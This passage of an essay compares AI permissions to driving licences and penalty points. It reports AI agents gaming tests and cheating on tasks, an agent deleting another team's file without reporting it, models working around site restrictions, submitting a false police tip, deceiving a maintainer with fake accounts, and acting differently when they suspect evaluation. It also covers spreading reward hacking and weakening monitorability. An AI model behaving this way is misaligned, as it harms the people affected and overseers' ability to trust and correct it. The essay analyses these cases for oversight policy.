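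This approach works only if we can estimate the error rate. For people, we estimate it from age, tests and records, which are all less informative about AI systems.

### No equivalent of age

Age is a useful proxy because children develop in roughly the same order and at roughly the same speed, so knowing someone's age gives us some information about many of their abilities. Tests of people benefit from the same regularity. If someone passes a law exam, we can assume that they can also read a calendar and remember a client's name, although the exam didn't cover either.

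An AI system's abilities may be very uneven, so we can't assume that a system that does well on a test will do well at other tasks. It might pass a law exam and then invent a court date. A high score is good evidence about tasks like those in the test, but nobody has shown that any score predicts an AI system's other abilities as reliably as age predicts a child's.

A score can also misrepresent the ability it is supposed to measure. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 leading models a set of cybersecurity problems and checked how they reached their answers. The models passed 41.5 per cent of the time on average, but solved the problem without cheating only 26.1 per cent of the time. Some had searched the internet for published solutions. The US standards agency NIST calls this kind of cheating "solution contamination", which means that an agent uses information it would not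 have in the setting the test imitates.

Researchers might eventually find a score that predicts behaviour across many systems. But unlike a child's age, a score can improve with practice, because developers can train a system on whatever the test measures. The other abilities that the score used to predict would not improve with it, so researchers would have to keep checking that the score still predicted behaviour.

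### When a system suspects a test

A driving test is better evidence of whether someone can drive safely than of whether they will when alone. Similarly, if an AI system suspects that it is being tested, its correct answers can still show what it can do, but its good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it will behave at other times.

AISI tested a version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), in 96 per cent of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a system behaves as its developers intend.

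Good behaviour in a test can be weak evidence that a system is trustworthy if the system suspects it is being tested. Suppose we initially think there is a 10 per cent chance that a system is untrustworthy. A trustworthy system always behaves well in the test. An untrustworthy one behaves badly 90 per cent of the time if it suspects nothing, but only 10 per cent of the time if it suspects a test. If the system behaves well and suspected nothing, the chance that it is untrustworthy falls to about 1 per cent. If it behaves well but did suspect a test, the chance falls only to about 9 per cent.

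How often a system suspects it is being tested matters only to the extent that suspicion changes its behaviour. cheema (2026) argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic has published too little about this effect. In Anthropic's audit, Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested appeared to affect a concrete choice in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But cheema found little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

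The same uncertainty affects comparisons between models. As the previous section described, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to trick a real software maintainer during one of AISI's tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether they did so because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested. If awareness was the cause, the improvement might disappear in ordinary use.

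*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model seems to think that it is in a simulation. Such a belief might seem to make the evidence weaker, since people do things in video games that they would never do to anyone real, and a system might likewise behave badly only because it thinks the people in a test are simulated. But when the researchers recreated the incident in simulations, Mythos 5 often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people.

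When an AI system suspects it is being tested, its good behaviour should probably count for less, but its bad behaviour should count for nearly as much as it otherwise would. Similarly, if a man fires a gun at someone after persuading himself, on poor evidence, that it is a toy, we might blame him less than a murderer, but we still shouldn't let him have a gun.

### What a cheating rate means

Because good behaviour in tests is weak evidence, we would also like to know how often a system breaks the rules over many ordinary tasks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched in December 2026, comes closer to measuring this. One of its tests measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent asked to free up space in a shared file store.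 It deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

An agent that cheats in 62.8 per cent of runs is clearly unsuitable for unsupervised work. It is harder to say whether a rate of 0.8 per cent is low enough. A large company might complete 10,000 comparable runs in a day, which would mean about 80 cases of cheating. That could be acceptable if the agent sorts holiday photographs, but not if it changes patients' prescriptions.

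An average can also hide where the cheating happens. A rate of 0.8 per cent could mean that the agent cheats in 0.8 per cent of runs in every scenario, or in 20 per cent of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. In the second case, a buyer should want to know which scenario it was, because the agent might be very safe for her purposes or far too risky.

A low limit on errors also requires a lot of evidence. The shop needed an error rate below 0.1 per cent before it could let an agent delete records alone. To be 95 per cent confident of this, it would have to see about 3,000 deletions in a row without a mistake, so even a hundred would show very little.

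Recorded rates of violations can be too low because some violations go unnoticed. AISI used an automated monitor to look for cheating in its own cybersecurity tests, and treats the results as minimum estimates because the monitor may miss some cases. NIST found cheating in 0.3 per cent of the logs from one cybersecurity test, while Kouremetis found it in 37.1 per cent of passes. The two figures cover different models and count different things, but part of the gap may come from how closely people looked. Undercounting may also get worse, since Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to catch an AI agent doing something wrong are weakening, some faster than they expected.

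It is unclear how well cheating on small tasks predicts behavior on important ones. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the view that such cheating is a warning about higher-stakes settings. A study by Anthropic offers some support for this view, as it found that models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. But a system might cheat on a trivial task and stop when someone's safety is involved, as many people do. Cheating on small tasks is a good reason to withhold important permissions until there is direct evidence, but it is a poor guide to how often the system would cheat if it had them.

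### New versions and identical copies

A driver's record is useful partly because she will be much the same person next year. A developer can replace an AI system overnight, and the old version's record is then only indirect evidence about the new one. A shared name is also a poor guide to how similar two versions are. Gray Swan's reports on Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen are dated six days apart, yet Hydrogen cheated more than twice as often as Neon.

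Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) cites experience with earlier models as one reason to think that newer ones are unlikely to have severe hidden faults. It also lists as a limitation that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they get larger. Both points are reasonable, and together they imply that the record of earlier models should count as evidence about a newer one, but as weaker evidence than it was about the earlier models themselves.

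We could treat a new version like a newly qualified driver. Until it had a record of its own, it would have fewer permissions and lose them after fewer violations. This need not take long, since a thousand copies each doing ten tasks a day would complete 10,000 tasks on the first day.

Copies of an AI system also share faults, so if one misreads a form, the rest probably will too. Suppose a hospital employs 1,000 clerks, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of misunderstanding a new form. About ten of them will get it wrong. If the hospital instead uses 1,000 copies of a system with the same error rate, there is a 99 per cent chance that every copy gets it right and a 1 per cent chance that every copy gets it wrong. The expected number of mistakes is the same, but the hospital can probably cope with ten and might not cope with a thousand.

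This justifies stricter limits where many failures at once would be much worse than the same number spread over time. It also justifies suspending every copy after one fails seriously. Banning all seventeen-year-olds from driving because one had crashed would be unfair to the others, who did nothing wrong and have their own abilities. That objection is much weaker for copies, though their users may still lose something they depend on.

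### The effect of other agents

Identical copies of an AI system can still behave differently in different situations. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, asked AI agents to write code and checked it with several tests, one of which contained a mistake. Agents could honestly submit correct code that failed this test, or report the mistake. The instructions forbade them to cheat by writing code just to pass the faulty test.

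Vaid found that 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents into teams where they could see their teammates' submitted code and whether it had been accepted. In the first round, before there were any submissions to see, 33 per cent cheated. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When agents working alone received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

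Seeing examples of cheating had an even larger effect. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 per cent cheated after seeing that a teammate had cheated and the result had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

Perhaps the agents were inferring what the people in charge really wanted, as a new employee does by watching what colleagues get away with. The effect of the extra sentence fits this explanation, but agents still often cheated after seeing a teammate's cheating rejected, which is hard to explain this way. The cause makes little difference to what the agents should be allowed to do. A company that has tested an agent alone shouldn't assume that the result holds for a team of agents, or even for the same agent with slightly different instructions. Graduated driving licences similarly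 let a new driver go out alone but not with a car full of friends.

### Taking permissions away

Anthropic provided an example of withdrawal in October 2026. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models took unintended actions on real websites. Some submitted a sensitive form when they should not have, and others worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access code. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the effects minimal.

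In one case, Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, suggesting that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The website marked the tip as spam. The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them in October.

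*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access in its internal evaluations. AISI had made a similar change. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that AISI's cybersecurity tests no longer include internet access as standard, as they did when Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs.

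Anthropic's threshold for withdrawing internet access was low, since the harm in its cases was small, but that makes sense when little is lost by withdrawing it, and many evaluations can run without the internet. A company that sells agents to browse the web would lose much more by cutting off its customers, so we can't infer from Anthropic's decision how much harm would lead such a company to do that.

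Both organisations removed the access instead of relying on an instruction not to misuse it. A driving ban works only if the driver obeys it, and most do. Kouremetis found that instructions are less dependable for current models. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more often when told not to.

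Withdrawing a permission from an AI system is simpler than disqualifying a driver in one respect, because penalty points have to warn and punish drivers as well as protect the public. If nobody thinks a system deserves to suffer, only its safety matters, so there is no need for a minimum ban, and the system can have its permission back as soon as there is good enough evidence that the fault has gone.

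### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are a good test of this approach because legislators have had to decide when to allow them on the road, how to record their violations and who is responsible for them. In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets ministers authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. Ministers must set out safety principles designed to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and make roads safer.

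The standard of a careful and competent driver is higher than the average level of safety on the roads, because the average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Suppose human drivers have ten serious crashes per ten million miles on average, careful and competent ones have six, and a driverless car has eight. Replacing average drivers with the car would prevent two crashes per ten million miles, but the car would not meet the standard.

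One argument for the stricter standard is that the car might replace careful drivers as well as careless ones, which could make the roads more dangerous. Another is that a fault would affect a whole fleet at once. But if the standard delays cars that would save lives, more people will die, and those deaths are easy to overlook because nobody can identify the people whom the cars would have saved.

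Showing that a self-driving car meets a standard for rare events takes a very long time. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, roughly the American rate. To be 95 per cent confident that a fleet does better, we would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. A fleet that drives two million miles a week would need almost three years to cover that distance, and its owner would probably have changed the software many times by then. Regulators therefore have to rely on less serious crashes and near misses, which happen more often but predict deaths imperfectly.

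California allows driverless cars onto its roads in stages, much as many states license teenage drivers. It issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and offering the cars to the public. For a long time the state had no good way to record their violations. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a driverless Waymo taxi after it made an illegal U-turn, but couldn't write a ticket because there was no driver. Under a state law that took effect in July 2026, officers can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which has to report it to the Department of Motor Vehicles. The notice carries no points, but the department can restrict or suspend a manufacturer's permit.

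Applying human penalty points to a fleet would make no sense. In the earlier example, a careful driver commits one detected violation every ten years, or one per 70,000 miles if she drives 7,000 miles a year. A fleet that drove exactly as carefully for two million miles a week would commit four violations in about a day, and four speeding offences are enough to disqualify a British driver. For a fleet, the number of violations per mile and whether the same violation keeps happening are more informative than the total.

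Repetition matters because it shows that a fault is shared and that an attempted repair has failed. By late 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted about twenty incidents that school year in which a Waymo taxi illegally passed a stopped school bus. Several happened after Waymo updated its software to prevent them. Each incident was evidence about every taxi with the same software, whereas one violation each by twenty human drivers would have been evidence about those twenty people. The incidents after the update were also evidence that Waymo had not yet understood the fault.

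Serious cases can justify withdrawing trust from a system without a long record. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to the company Cruise. The car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about twenty feet as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were not safe and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. The department was right to consider the company's honesty, because regulators depend on companies for most of what they know about these cars, and a company that misleads them makes its cars' whole record less credible.

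The British Act is clearer about who is responsible for a violation. Each authorised vehicle has an authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how the vehicle drives itself. A person in the driving seat generally commits no offence through the way the car drives while the self-driving feature is on, but she remains responsible for matters such as insurance and must take over when the car gives a valid signal to do so. The regulator can fine the company or withdraw the authorisation. Under an earlier law, the insurer pays anyone the car injures and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

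These rules place every burden on a person or a company, so they work equally well whether or not the car is any kind of agent.

### Bundles of obligations

Some AI systems may be hard to connect with anyone who can answer for them. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues propose that societies could sometimes give obligations to the systems themselves. They regard personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society confers, often to solve a practical problem, rather than a property that we discover. A society can confer some parts of the bundle without the others, so a system might be able to sign contracts and face sanctions for breaking them without having a right to vote, own land or stay switched on.

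This resembles Anderson's view that calling someone autonomous places them within a package of thresholds and entitlements. The approach is useful for AI because a legislature could decide whether an AI agent may sign contracts by considering what would happen if it did, without settling whether the agent is conscious or rational.

One objection is that companies would use such systems to escape liability. Suppose a delivery firm registers its booking agent as a person and gives it $1,000. The agent breaks a contract worth $500,000, and the firm tells the customer to sue the agent.

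A legislature could respond by requiring each agent to have insurance that covers the largest contract it may sign, or by making the owner pay whatever the agent can't. Lawmakers already use rules of this kind to deal with companies that use subsidiaries with no money to avoid liability. But if the owner has to pay anyway, the customer could sue the owner directly, and it is unclear why the agent needs to be a legal person.

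The proposal is more useful when nobody can find the owner. An agent might go on trading after the person who started it had died, or after a company had dissolved. Similarly, a creditor can already ask a court to seize a ship and sell it to pay a debt, even if the owner is abroad and refuses to appear. This works because the ship is valuable and can't easily leave once seized. An agent would likewise need assets that a court could reach. So there is a reasonable case for giving some obligations to agents without owners, but a much weaker one when the owner is easy to find.

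### Who sets the lines?

Another objection is that if thresholds depend on purposes, whoever sets them can choose purposes that suit themselves. AI companies profit when their systems have more permissions. They might also resist any right for AI systems that would cost them money, however good the case for it.

Companies already set many of the thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* describes changes to two thresholds in the company's safety policy, one for the automation of AI research and the other for biological and chemical weapons. It also includes a review of the risk assessment by Claude, which is not an independent reviewer because it is Anthropic's own model. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), most public data on the safety of AI models come from the developers' own tests.

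Outside review helps, but how much it helps depends on its terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed part of that report for the research group METR. They relied entirely on what Anthropic had written, and Anthropic could have redacted their review or stopped them from publishing it. It did neither, and they say they changed none of their conclusions. This is to Anthropic's credit, but readers would have more reason to trust the next review if Anthropic could not redact or block it.

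One reply to the objection is that it applies to every way of setting thresholds. If permissions depended on whether a system was truly a moral agent, someone would still have to decide which systems were, and companies would try to influence that decision too. Their influence would probably be harder to expose, because outsiders can count crashes and false police tips but can't easily check a claim about a system's inner nature.

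This reply shows that the pragmatic approach is no worse than the alternative, but not who should set the thresholds. A sensible principle is that people may set a threshold themselves if they would suffer the harm from setting it badly. A shop can decide how many wrong refunds it will tolerate because it pays for them, but it shouldn't decide alone how well an agent must protect customers' medical details, because a leak would harm the customers. By this principle, Anthropic may decide how much cheating to accept in its own office work, but a legislature or regulator should set the standard for systems that can send tips to the police or drive on public roads.
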